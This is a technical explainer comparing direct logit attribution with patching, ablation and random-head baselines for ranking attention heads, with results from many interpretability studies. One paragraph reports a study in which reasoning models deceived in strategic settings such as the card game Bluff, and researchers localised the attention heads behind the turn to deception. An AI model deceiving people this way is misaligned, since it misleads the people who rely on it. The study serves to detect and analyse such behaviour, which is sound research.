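Readout shifts also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. On the 0-to-1 scale, a word ranked first and a word ranked 25th differ by only 0.0001, and changing the scale moved the layer with the largest effect by about fifteen layers. On a second task, in which the model tracks objects as they swap places, Mazaheri changed only which prompts supplied the patched activations. Four prompt pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components out of 42, but only 14 were significant in all four. Ten of the twelve components whose significance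 varied were individual heads in layer 39 with very small effects.

Gupta and colleagues studied TabPFN-2.5, a model that predicts a number from a table of data. Each of its 18 layers has three heads that combine information across columns. In one experiment, the table had 50 columns of random numbers, and the model had to predict the square of their sum. They corrupted the table by adding 3 to ten of the columns, then restored each head's clean output in turn and calculated a restoration score from the predicted number, over 512 samples.

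The highest score was 13.2%, for head 0 in layer 5. The two largest scores by absolute size were −25.5%, for head 1 in layer 17, and −18.5%, for head 2 in layer 13. Patching in these two heads' clean outputs moved the prediction further from its clean value, so a ranking by absolute size would have put them ahead of the head that helped most.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the clean outputs of these late heads no longer fit a residual stream that the corruption has already altered. If so, the negative scores need not mean that the heads normally work against the answer, as GPT-2's negative name movers do. The heads can still matter, since ablating head 1 had its largest effect in the same layer, 17, where it changed the prediction by 0.035 standard deviations. The absolute size of a score can thus point to a head that affects the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the head helps.

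Attention patterns could also mislead in their other dataset. In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 concentrated their attention on a few columns to nearly the same degree, but ablating head 2 had the largest effect of any head in the experiment, while ablating head 0 had almost none.

### DLA against attention patterns

Gema and colleagues tested whether DLA is better than attention patterns at finding the heads that retrieve facts from a long text. They used questions that the model cannot answer by copying. If a sentence in the text links Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, for example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and push the residual stream towards "Yuki". Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the word the model then produces. With one such method, the top head's score fell from 0.97 on copying questions to 0.03 on the non-copying ones.

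Their method, LOCOS, splits a head's DLA by the token it came from. For source token $j$,

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, \left(u_y \cdot W_O v_j\right)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to that token, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only there, and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the answer token. The score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the relevant sentence, minus the sum for an average stretch of the same length elsewhere. In an invented example from the paper, a 12-token sentence contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, which is 0.23 per 12 tokens. LOCOS gives the head about 4.5. Plain DLA would give it 63, nearly all from text that has nothing to do with the question.

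They then ablated the top heads on 800 new questions by replacing each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with its average, so the head could no longer select which tokens to attend to. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
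| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by attention weight, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by copying score, measured on copying questions | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by copying score, measured on the new type of question | 0.337 |
| Random heads, 5 to 50 at a time | 0.358 to 0.402 |

The second-best method is the fairest comparison because it differs from LOCOS only in using the attention weight in place of the DLA term. Across six models, LOCOS did clearly better on three, about the same on two, and worse on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating its top 20 heads left a score of 0.369, compared with 0.118 for the attention version. Ranking with DLA was therefore more reliable overall across these models.

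One objection is that the test is circular, because LOCOS selects heads that push towards the answer, so removing them must make the answer less likely. As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from irrelevant parts of the text. This did no more damage than removing random heads. The control only partly answers the objection, because a head that pushes against the answer when it reads the relevant sentence also gets a negative score, and removing such a head shouldn't hurt. Better evidence is that ablating the LOCOS heads left the models' arithmetic and their recall of facts from training intact. The random heads came from the whole model, although the LOCOS heads in Qwen3 are concentrated in late layers.

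LOCOS also ranked several layer-0 heads of Gemma-3-12B among its top ten, but activation patching did not. The direct contribution of these layer-0 heads may be an artefact that later layers cancel, or the heads may be part of a group whose other members compensate when one is patched. Gema and colleagues could not tell which. The top tens from LOCOS and patching shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B, so the paper presents the LOCOS heads as collectively important.

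Attention over whole layers can also mislead. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies a transformer variant in which each layer assigns weights to the outputs of earlier parts of the network. In the MLP layers, the initial token vectors had less than half the weight of the current block's output, but removing them lowered the right answer's log-probability by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the current block's output.

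### DLA as a guide to steering

Zeng and colleagues used DLA to decide which heads to adjust so that a chatbot would follow its operator's instructions when a user's conflict with them, which models often fail to do. When the operator asked for answers in English and the user asked for French, Llama-3.1-8B followed the operator in 7 to 11% of tests. For each head, they calculated how much the tokens of each instruction contributed to the logit of the first word of the reply, and they selected heads where the user's instruction contributed more. In those heads, they multiplied the information read from the operator's instruction by 3.5 and the information read from the user's by 0.25.

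They compared this selection with several others on four types of prompt. They also counted how often the model collapsed into repetitive text.

| Heads adjusted | Operator's instruction followed | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by DLA | 79 to 86% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient × activation | 79 to 86% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 81 to 86% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 59 to 69% | 0.35% |
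| Only those that DLA did not select | 5 to 16% | 0.38% |

Adjusting the heads that DLA rejected had almost no effect, so DLA identified the heads that mattered for this intervention. Adjusting all heads worked as well as adjusting only the selected ones. The benefit of selecting heads was fewer collapses, though collapses were rare in every case.

Like attribution patching, the gradient-based selection includes the effects of later layers. It gave almost the same results as DLA, so those effects seem to have added little here. Zeng and colleagues conclude that DLA recovers essentially the same heads, but equal accuracy doesn't establish that, since different sets of heads could work equally well.

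The gap between the DLA set and the random half may come partly from their sizes. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share the vectors that the method adjusts, and the method adjusts a whole group if any of its heads qualifies. The DLA set may therefore cover well over half of the model. The experiment tests how well DLA chooses heads to amplify and suppress, not how much each head contributes on its own.

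### Brain-like heads against attribution patching

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* tests ranking heads by their similarity to human brain activity, which depends on neither movement nor the answer. People and models both completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. Electrodes recorded the people's brain activity. A head got a high brain score if the patterns it represented similarly also produced similar brain signals. The researchers also scored every head by attribution patching.

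Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between the two scores was 0.017. The researchers then zeroed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads, averaged over five random sets. Removing the top 12.5% of heads by attribution patching lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did. For the brain ranking, the excess loss peaked at 12.8 points, when 24.5% of the heads had been removed. Removing the brain-like heads still did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 of the 5,120 heads by patching score lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

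Attribution patching only estimates the results of full patching, but the two agreed closely on that model. Their scores had a correlation of 0.983, and 19 of their top 20 heads were the same.

What a head attends to can be a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. Some heads attend to the symbol that appears only once in the pattern, which is often the answer and is also where people tend to look. Removing the heads that best fitted this description did less damage than removing the same number of random heads, and the gap was 14 percentage points once 30% of all heads were removed. The random heads were not matched by layer, so some of that gap may reflect where the heads sit in the model.

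## When direct logit attribution and intervention disagree

DLA picked the right head in the three-dimensional example because no layer came after the heads. Suppose a later layer reads the second number of the residual stream and adds 0.3 times that number to the first. In the corrupted run the second number is 0, so this layer adds nothing and the logit difference is still −0.6. Restoring head A's clean output raises the second number by 5, so the later layer adds 1.5 to the logit difference, on top of the 0.1 that head A adds directly.

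| Head restored | DLA of the change | Added by the later layer | Total change | Logit difference after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| C | −1.2 | 0.15 | −1.05 | −1.65 |

DLA still ranks head B first, by a factor of twelve, but patching now ranks head A first. Residual movement also ranks head A first, but only by luck. If the later layer wrote −0.3 times the second number instead, restoring head A would lower the logit difference by 1.4, but head A's residual movement and DLA would not change.

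### Direct and total effects

The total effect of a head is the change in the logit difference when a researcher replaces the head's output and lets every later layer recompute. The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps its old output, so that the replacement reaches the answer only by staying in the residual stream. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the two are related exactly, provided the final rescaling stays fixed:

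$$\text{total effect} = \delta \cdot d + \sum_{c} \Delta a_c \cdot d$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the head's output, $d$ is the answer direction, and $\Delta a_c$ is the resulting change in the output of each later component $c$. DLA computes the first term from stored outputs. The second term depends on how later components respond, so finding it requires running the model again or estimating the response with a gradient.

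DLA therefore credits each addition to the component that made it, regardless of what caused the component to make it. In the example, the later layer gets credit for the 1.5 it adds after head A's patch, although it would have added nothing without head A. DLA also counts only what a head writes at the last position. Like patching at that position alone, it gives no credit to the heads in GPT-2 small that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence.

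An intervention can also isolate direct effects. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to replace most of the attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B with a kind that needed less compute, keeping full attention only where it was necessary. To score each head, they replaced its output with its value from a corrupted prompt and froze the outputs of later attention layers at their clean values, so later heads couldn't compensate. They called the high-scoring heads "receivers". They then used path patching to find "senders", earlier heads that matter because they feed the receivers, and repeated the search from those senders. For retrieving facts from long texts, the search found no new heads after about two rounds. DLA could rank a head that is only a sender near the bottom. As they describe it, the procedure leaves later MLP layers free to respond, so its "direct" effect is somewhat broader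 than the first term above.

### A wrong sign in the middle of a calculation

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, compared DLA with ablation in five open models that sometimes write one wrong sign in an otherwise correct calculation. Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 for a determinant whose value is 83 because it wrote a minus where the method called for a plus. They collected these errors from determinant and integration-by-parts problems, and replayed each model's solution up to the token before the wrong sign. They measured the logit of the written sign minus that of the other sign. On an error, a head with positive DLA therefore pushes towards the mistake.

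In Qwen, head 44 of layer 77 had the highest direct logit attribution of any attention head on determinants. Across 59 errors, it contributed an average of 0.36 to the wrong sign's lead. On 147 new errors, the wrong sign led by 5.19 logits. Ablating the head reduced that lead by 0.17 and corrected none of the signs.

Some of the gap between 0.36 and 0.17 may come from using mean ablation, which keeps whatever the head adds on every prompt, while DLA counts it. The bigger problem is that ranking first doesn't show that a head matters much, since some head always comes first. Even a loss of the full 0.36 would have been only 7% of the lead. The MLP layers mattered much more here. When Agarwal and colleagues ablated five MLP layers together, removing the part of their output that separates plus from minus, the lead fell by 2.52 and 24 signs flipped, compared with about 2 for random sets of five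 layers.

Other models gave larger disagreements, in both directions.

| Head | Task | DLA on discovery errors | Change in the lead after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 77, head 44 | determinants | +0.36 | −0.17 (held-out) |
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 when repeated (discovery) |
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | integration by parts | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 when repeated (discovery) |
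| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 5 | integration by parts | about 0 | −1.01 (discovery), −0.45 (held-out) |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 4 | integration by parts | −0.01 | +1.36 (discovery), +0.51 (held-out) |

The Phi-4 head had the largest DLA of any head in the study, above every MLP layer in its own model on both tasks, but removing it did almost nothing. Several layers writing the same sign cannot explain this alone, because the lead would still have dropped by 2.89 logits if the other layers' outputs had not changed. Something must have changed in response, as in self-repair. Given Phi-4's typical lead of 17.8 logits, a smaller final scale could account for the result only if removing one head shrank the scale by roughly 14%. Later layers therefore probably responded as well.

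In Gemma, direct logit attribution erred in the opposite direction. The late heads add nothing along the answer direction, but ablating them shifted the lead, presumably because later MLP layers use their output. Zeroing all the heads that pushed towards the wrong sign cut the lead by 1.64 on 70 discovery errors and by 0.80 on 73 held-out ones, while zeroing control heads changed it by at most 0.02. The paper states that zeroing any single head cut the lead by at most 0.46 logits, but head 5 exceeded that on the discovery errors.

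Agarwal and colleagues conclude that every head needs to be tested by ablation, but they ablated only 5 to 12 heads per model, chosen from the DLA ranking. For Gemma, that ranking was based on differences between numbers close to zero. It could easily have left out an influential head with no direct contribution, so the study shows that DLA overlooks such heads but not how many there are.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by steering, subtracting the minus direction from the residual stream at the layers they had identified. At the strongest dose, this flipped between 4% and 93% of the held-out minus errors, depending on the model and task. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases. In Llama-3.3-70B, the subtraction also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants but none of 72 correct plus signs, so it removed minus signs whether they were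 right or wrong.

Phi-4 had the clearest location and resisted steering most. In 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors, the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network, but steering flipped only about 4% on either task. The paper presents this as evidence that finding where a model makes a decision doesn't give control over it. But it measures location with a logit-lens readout, and Phi-4 failed the ablation tests as well. Removing its five chosen MLP layers cut the lead by only 0.19 on held-out determinants, while removing random sets of five layers cut it by 2.70 on average. For Phi-4, then, the readout failed to predict the effects of either steering or ablation. The result is weaker evidence about whether a site that passes an ablation test will also respond to steering.

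### Writers and cancellers

Ranking heads by the absolute size of a score hides a different kind of error. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth pair. For example, if the hidden rule is "A when the sum exceeds 7, otherwise B", the correct label for 6,3 is A. The rules came from two families, which Wang calls hierarchical and modular.

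Wang used DLA to shortlist 20 to 30 heads per model and task, including heads with negative scores. Wang then intervened on each head, using pairs of prompts with the same question but a different rule in the examples. The intervention changed only the head's direct contribution to the answer, and its effect was measured as a share of the gap between the two prompts. Wang called heads that moved the answer at least 5% of the way towards the right label "writers", and heads that moved it at least 5% the other way "cancellers". There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each task in which it qualified.

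After fixing the groups, Wang zeroed each one on 500 new prompts per setting. The table shows the resulting change in the logit difference between the right and wrong labels, in the original units.

| Rules and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
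| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

A researcher who ablated all fourteen heads in the first row together would have measured no effect and might have dismissed them. In all six settings, the signs of the direct effects correctly predicted what happened when Wang removed each group and let the rest of the model respond. This is good evidence that direct scores are a useful guide, as long as they keep their signs.

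The accuracy gains are less certain. The models were not much better than chance at choosing between two labels, and when Wang replaced the cancellers with their average outputs instead of zeros, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. With averages, removing both groups in the first row lowered the logit difference by 0.17, so the perfect cancellation depended on using zeros.

Wang then ranked all heads by the absolute size of their mean-ablation effect and took the top 20 in each setting. The top 20 lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers on the hierarchical tasks, and 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers on the modular tasks. The kind of head ranked as most important therefore depended on the task, even though the prompts differed only in the rule.

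Only 27 of the 120 places on the six lists went to a writer or a canceller. Wang says little about this mismatch, but much of it probably arises because the lists rank heads by total effect, whereas the groups came from direct effects. Wang's shortlist and 5% threshold must also have excluded some heads.

The sign of a head's effect can also change with the task. In Pythia-410M, zeroing the heads that acted as cancellers on the hierarchical task lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 on an antonym task, so the same heads helped there.

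### Summed attribution against three interventions

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, worked out when DLA should agree with intervention and then measured how closely the two agreed. They gave Pythia-410M a sequence of 200 letters, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, followed by 50 As. They measured the logit difference between two possible next words, "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They wanted to explain the count effect, which is the change in that logit difference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

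Let $s_i(x)$ be the DLA of head $i$ on prompt $x$, and let $F$ be the change in DLA between the two counts, summed over a set of heads. If DLA told the whole story, zeroing the set would lower the logit difference by exactly the sum of the $s_i(x)$. Li and colleagues write the actual result as

$$m_{\text{ablated}}(x) = m(x) - \sum_i s_i(x) + \xi(x)$$

where $\xi(x)$ collects everything DLA leaves out, such as the response of later layers and the change in the final scale. Averaging over each kind of prompt and subtracting gives

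$$\text{count effect removed} = F - \left(\bar{\xi}_{\text{high}} - \bar{\xi}_{\text{low}}\right)$$

Any effect of later layers that is the same on both kinds of prompt therefore cancels out. Patching replaces each head's output with its average output on prompts with the other count. The same steps then give $F$ plus or minus the average leftover on the prompts under test, and nothing cancels.

Their theorem is that if none of these leftover terms exceeds some number $\varepsilon$, the effect of ablation and the effects of patching in both directions all lie within $\varepsilon$ of $F$. The theorem doesn't establish that $\varepsilon$ is small in any real model, but it shows why weak behaviours are harder to attribute. Scores expressed as a share of the count effect can be off by up to $\varepsilon$ divided by that effect. The count effect was 0.24 when all the Bs came first and 3.18 when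 the letters were in random order, so an error of 0.1 logits is 42% of the first and 3% of the second.

Li and colleagues sampled 500 sets of heads for each of four letter orders and compared their summed DLA with the effects of ablation and patching. Across the orders, the correlation with ablation was between 0.84 and 0.92. With patching it was between 0.76 and 0.85 for high-count outputs in low-count prompts, and between 0.79 and 0.88 in the other direction. DLA agreed better with ablation than with patching in every order, perhaps because of the cancellation described above. These correlations are high, but correlation ignores scale. DLA could overstate the effect of every set threefold and still correlate at 0.9, and it overstated the effect of Phi-4's head by more than that.

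They also selected the same number of heads with each of several rules and tested each set together. A set's score is the share of the count effect that ablation removed plus the share that patching reproduced, so a perfect score is 2.

| Order of the letters | Search using joint interventions | DLA | Patching one head at a time | Norm of the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1.880 | 1.880 | 1.865 | 0.451 |
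| Cs first | 1.414 | 1.352 | 1.285 | 0.523 |
| Alternating | 1.830 | 1.765 | 1.695 | 0.614 |
| Random | 1.689 | 1.611 | 1.520 | 0.488 |

The last column is the closest to a direct comparison of residual movement and DLA, and DLA does much better. DLA also does better than single-head patching, but the patching candidates were limited to the 192 of the model's 384 heads that DLA had already shortlisted, and they were ranked by patching in one direction although the final score used both. The comparison therefore cannot show that DLA finds better heads than patching would find in the whole model.

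The joint search, which ablated and patched growing sets of heads, did at least as well as DLA every time. Except when the Bs came first, the DLA sets were slightly better at removing the count effect and clearly worse at reproducing it. All of these interventions were at the last position, where DLA is also computed, so the agreement is not evidence about heads that act at earlier positions in the prompt.

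### Does patching remove the thing under study?

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* contains the best argument for preferring attribution. Its models see four to eight examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and must work out that the question mark means plus, although one of the examples follows a different rule. The paper looks for late heads that fail to settle this conflict. Patching an early head with its output from a prompt without the bad example removes much of the conflict, so a researcher could mistake the early head for one that settles it. Direct logit attribution scores the late heads with the conflict still in place.

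That mistake is real, but the restoration score itself is correct. The early head does help cause the wrong answer, and its total effect includes everything that follows. The mistake is to infer the head's role from its total effect. A patch that holds later components at their corrupted values would avoid this, because the conflict would still be present for the late heads and the score would count only the early head's direct contribution. Wang's second step was an intervention of this kind. The choice that matters is between direct and total effects, and researchers can measure either by intervention.

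DLA has a version of the same problem. The paper scores a late head by how much its DLA for the right rule falls when the bad example appears. When the researchers masked the early heads most sensitive to that example, the scores of the top late heads in Qwen3-4B dropped more than they did after masking random heads. A late head's score therefore depends partly on what earlier heads pass to it, and doesn't distinguish a head that correctly processes corrupted input from one that mishandles good input.

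The paper acknowledges that attribution "does not guarantee causal influence" and also ablates the heads. Removing the five late heads with the highest scores improved performance under conflict by 10.3% in Qwen3-0.6B, in relative terms, but by only 0.9 to 1.6% in the three larger models, where the reported spread was about as large as the gain. Removing random heads made performance slightly worse. Removing early heads, which the paper chose by multiplying attention by the relative change in the head's output, helped more in some cases, with a gain of 11.1% for eight heads in Llama-3.2-3B. The relative change measures residual movement, and it was useful here because it can pick up heads that act through later ones, which DLA tends to miss.

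### Which score to rank by

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Rank heads by | Then test by |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads write the answer at the last position? | Signed DLA | Patching with later components frozen |
| Which heads respond to the difference between two prompts and write the result? | Change in DLA between the runs, with its sign | Patching in both directions |
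| Which heads does the model depend on by any route? | Single-head ablation or patching, or attribution patching in a large model | Ablating the chosen heads together on new prompts |
| Which earlier heads supply the ones that write the answer? | Path patching, with residual movement as a rough first filter | Blocking the route through the later heads |
| Which heads could change the behaviour? | Any of the above, as a shortlist | The intended change itself, on right and wrong answers |

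If the shortlist selects heads by absolute size, the researcher should separate positive and negative heads before ablating any heads as a group. Adding some heads with low DLA but large movement also helps, since Gemma's late heads would otherwise have been missed.

The final claim has to rest on an intervention because it is about what the model would do if a head's output were different. DLA scores add up to the logit difference in every run, even if removing the top-ranked head would leave the model's answers unchanged, as it nearly did in Phi-4. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the ablation ranking of GPT-2 small's 144 heads barely changed between discovery and held-out examples, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Because a stable ranking only orders the heads, the study also compared its top heads with matched random ones.

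## Measuring the random-head floor

Whether a restoration score of 0.2 is high depends on what other heads would have scored. In Liu's test of every set of three attention layers, the average set scored 0.18, so 0.2 would have been an ordinary result. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, patched random sets of eight heads in Qwen3-14B while the model chose diagnosis codes for hospital patients. The median score was 0.01 at most, so 0.2 would have been a clear finding there.

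### Building the floor

The random-head floor is the distribution of scores that randomly chosen heads get when treated the same way as the selected heads. For a selected set of five heads, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the five heads on the discovery examples and fix the list.
2. Patch or ablate them on the held-out examples and record the score.
3. Draw five heads at random, leaving out the selected ones.
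4. Apply the same intervention to the random heads, with the same held-out examples, token positions, type of replacement value and measure.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, ideally a thousand, and keep every score.
6. Report the selected set's score beside the whole distribution, for example its mean and its 5th and 95th percentiles.

Scoring a thousand random draws of heads on 100 held-out examples takes 100,000 runs of the model. If the score is only the average of the heads' separate effects, a researcher can skip these runs and average random sets of the existing single-head scores. This does not work for heads patched together, because their joint effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

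The usual summary is a Monte Carlo p-value. If $k$ of $B$ random sets match or beat the selected set, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the selected set as one of the possible draws. Without this correction, a set that beat all ten random sets would get a p-value of zero, which ten draws cannot justify.

| Random sets drawn | Smallest possible p | Random sets that can match or beat the selected set with p still below 0.05 |
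|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | impossible |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 49 |

More draws also make the p-value more precise. If 5% of all possible sets would match the selected one, a hundred draws estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points, and a thousand draws to within about 1.4.

A small p-value means that few other sets of heads do as well on these examples. It does not measure how much the result would vary with different examples, which needs a separate confidence interval.

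### Which heads to draw from

Uniform draws take heads from anywhere in the model, so they test whether the selected heads matter more than arbitrary ones. Layer-matched draws take the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set contains. They are usually the better control for a claim about particular heads, because a set can beat uniform draws just because its heads are in layers where any disturbance does a lot of damage.

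Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used layer-matched random heads as controls for their patches. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They found 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 that work out which panel to read. When they copied these heads' outputs from a run with a different image and question, the model read the panel in its own image at the position selected in the other run in 85.9% of cases. With random heads, each matched to the layer of one of the 16, this happened in at most 0.1% of cases.

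That model has 32 heads per layer, so there were plenty of other heads to draw from. GPT-2 small has 12, so if a researcher selects seven heads from one layer, only five remain, too few for a layer-matched draw. The researcher then has to select fewer heads or match by groups of neighbouring layers.

Whether random sets may overlap with the selected one also affects the result. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the comparison with random circuits into a hypothesis test. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between components and drew 100 random circuits for each test. A published circuit passed if they could conclude, at the 0.05 level, that it beat at least 90% of random circuits, which by the binomial distribution meant beating at least 96 of the 100.

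They tested four published circuits, including the one for the name task, by removing each from its model. All four passed when the random circuits contained only connections outside the published one. The circuit for completing Python documentation failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and so could share connections with the published one.

Their tests also exposed a problem with replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt. On two tasks in GPT-2 small, replacing every activation did less damage than replacing only those in the published circuit. A likely reason is that replacing everything amounts to an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing a part mixes two prompts. As a result, replacing larger random circuits never did as much damage as replacing the published one. When the replacement was zeros, larger random circuits did eventually do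 as much damage, so the floor depends on the replacement value as well as on the pool.

### The best of 144 heads

A random-head floor does not protect against false positives if the researcher measures it on the same examples used to select the heads. Suppose no head in GPT-2 small affects a behaviour and each head's score is pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 144 heads would score about 0.13, and the top five would average about 0.11. The averages of random sets of five heads would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.022. The top five would therefore sit almost five standard deviations above the floor, and a test with a thousand random draws would give p = 0.001.

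There are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144. By definition, no random set of five can have a higher average score than the five highest-scoring heads on the examples used to score them.

Scoring the heads on held-out examples removes this advantage. The noise that raised five heads to the top on the discovery examples does not recur on new ones, so their expected score falls to 0, in the middle of the floor. Heads with a real effect keep most of their score.

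Merrill and Srivastava (2026) may show a mild case in *The Point of No Return*. They placed four reasoning models in situations where lying is advantageous, such as a card game called Bluff, and found the sentence at which each model's written reasoning turned to deception. They then replaced heads' outputs on that sentence with outputs from an honest sentence that continued the same text. For each model, they chose the smallest set of top-ranked heads that at least halved the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens on a validation set. On new examples from the same game, these sets reduced that probability by between 45.5% and 75.4%, so at least one set no longer halved it.

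Choosing how many heads to include is also a selection step, so it needs its own data. Gandikota and colleagues used 200 pairs of runs to rank all 1,152 heads and another 100 to choose the size of the set. Their rule, fixed in advance, was to try set sizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads and take the smallest that produced the expected answer in 80% of cases, or the best size if none did. They then tested the chosen set on 500 further pairs.

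Held-out data does not filter out heads that affect almost everything the model writes. Saha Roy showed this by scoring all 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B at positions where the model was writing ordinary prose and had no decision to make, using a random letter as the "answer" at each position. After a correction for the number of tests, the procedure still marked 309 heads as significantly helpful and 282 as significantly harmful. These effects are too numerous to be noise, so they would probably reappear on new examples, but they have nothing to do with diagnosis. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's score at the neutral positions from its score at real decisions. To check this subtraction, Saha Roy tested one half of the neutral positions against the other half, and no head came out as significant.

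### The GPT-2 copying audit

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* applies most of this procedure to GPT-2 small, after correcting the misplaced hook described earlier. The study made 200 repeated word lists for the model to complete and used half of them to choose the five heads whose ablation most reduced the log-probability of the right word. It then measured the effect of ablating those heads on the other half and compared it with the effects of 1,000 uniform and 1,000 layer-matched random draws of heads.

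The table gives the average fall in log-probability per head, in nats (natural-log units). Brackets show the 5th and 95th percentiles of the random draws. The last three rows are for simple addition, a second task the audit used to test whether the heads matter especially for copying.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Uniform random heads, copying | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
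| Layer-matched random heads, copying | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Selected heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Uniform random heads, copying minus addition | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |
| p-value for copying minus addition | 0.078 | 0.001 |

A fall of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third, while a fall of 0.051 cuts it by 5%. None of the 2,000 random sets for GPT-2 small matched the selected set, so p = 0.001 against both floors. The 95% confidence interval over examples, 0.353 to 0.474, is also far above both floors. These effects are averages of separate single-head ablations. The study never removed the five heads together, so it does not show how much copying depends on them as a group.

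The audit built the two floors differently, though they look similar. The layer-matched draws exclude the selected heads, while about one in six uniform draws includes at least one of them. From the published averages, the five selected heads account for about half of the summed effects of all 144. Excluding them would have lowered the uniform floor from 0.029 to about 0.015. The layer-matched floor is more than three times this lower value, so the other heads in the selected layers matter more than heads elsewhere in the model. For DistilGPT2, excluding the selected heads would lower the uniform floor from 0.080 to about 0.042, which is below the layer-matched floor. Including the selected heads raises the uniform floor and makes the test slightly harder to pass, so it does not weaken the audit's conclusion.

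The addition task gives a much weaker result for GPT-2 small. Ablating the selected heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sum, by about 0.27 nats on average, which leaves a difference of 0.139 in favour of copying. This is about thirteen times the random average of 0.011, but random sets vary widely on this measure because some heads matter more for copying and others more for addition. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large, which gives p = 0.078. Reporting only the averages would therefore have overstated the evidence that the selected heads are specific to copying.

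The study then repeated the analysis once with 500 examples per task, under a commitment made in advance to report the result either way. The advantage over random heads on copying remained, with p = 0.001 against both floors. The difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056, and 273 random sets had a difference at least as large, so p = 0.274. The first run's larger difference of 0.078 was therefore probably due to chance in which examples were drawn. GPT-2 small gets none of the addition questions right, so a fall in log-probability on addition probably reflects general disruption to the model more than a loss of arithmetic.

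The five selected heads are heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1, and head 0 of layer 11, the last layer. Elhage and colleagues traced this kind of copying to two heads working in sequence. The first marks each word with the word before it, and the second, in a later layer, uses the marks to find what followed the current word last time. A head in layer 0 reads only the initial token vectors, so it can do the first step but not the second. The selection therefore has no obvious candidate for most of the mechanism. Several heads may be able to do the second step, in which case ablating any one would have little effect.

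In the layer-matched control, the other heads in layers 0 and 1 did not score highly, so damage to an arbitrary early head is not enough to ruin copying. But the model may still need the three selected heads in layer 0 to read any text, and the addition result is consistent with that. The comparison between tasks used only uniform draws. A layer-matched version would have tested whether the selected heads are more specific to copying than other heads in the same layers.

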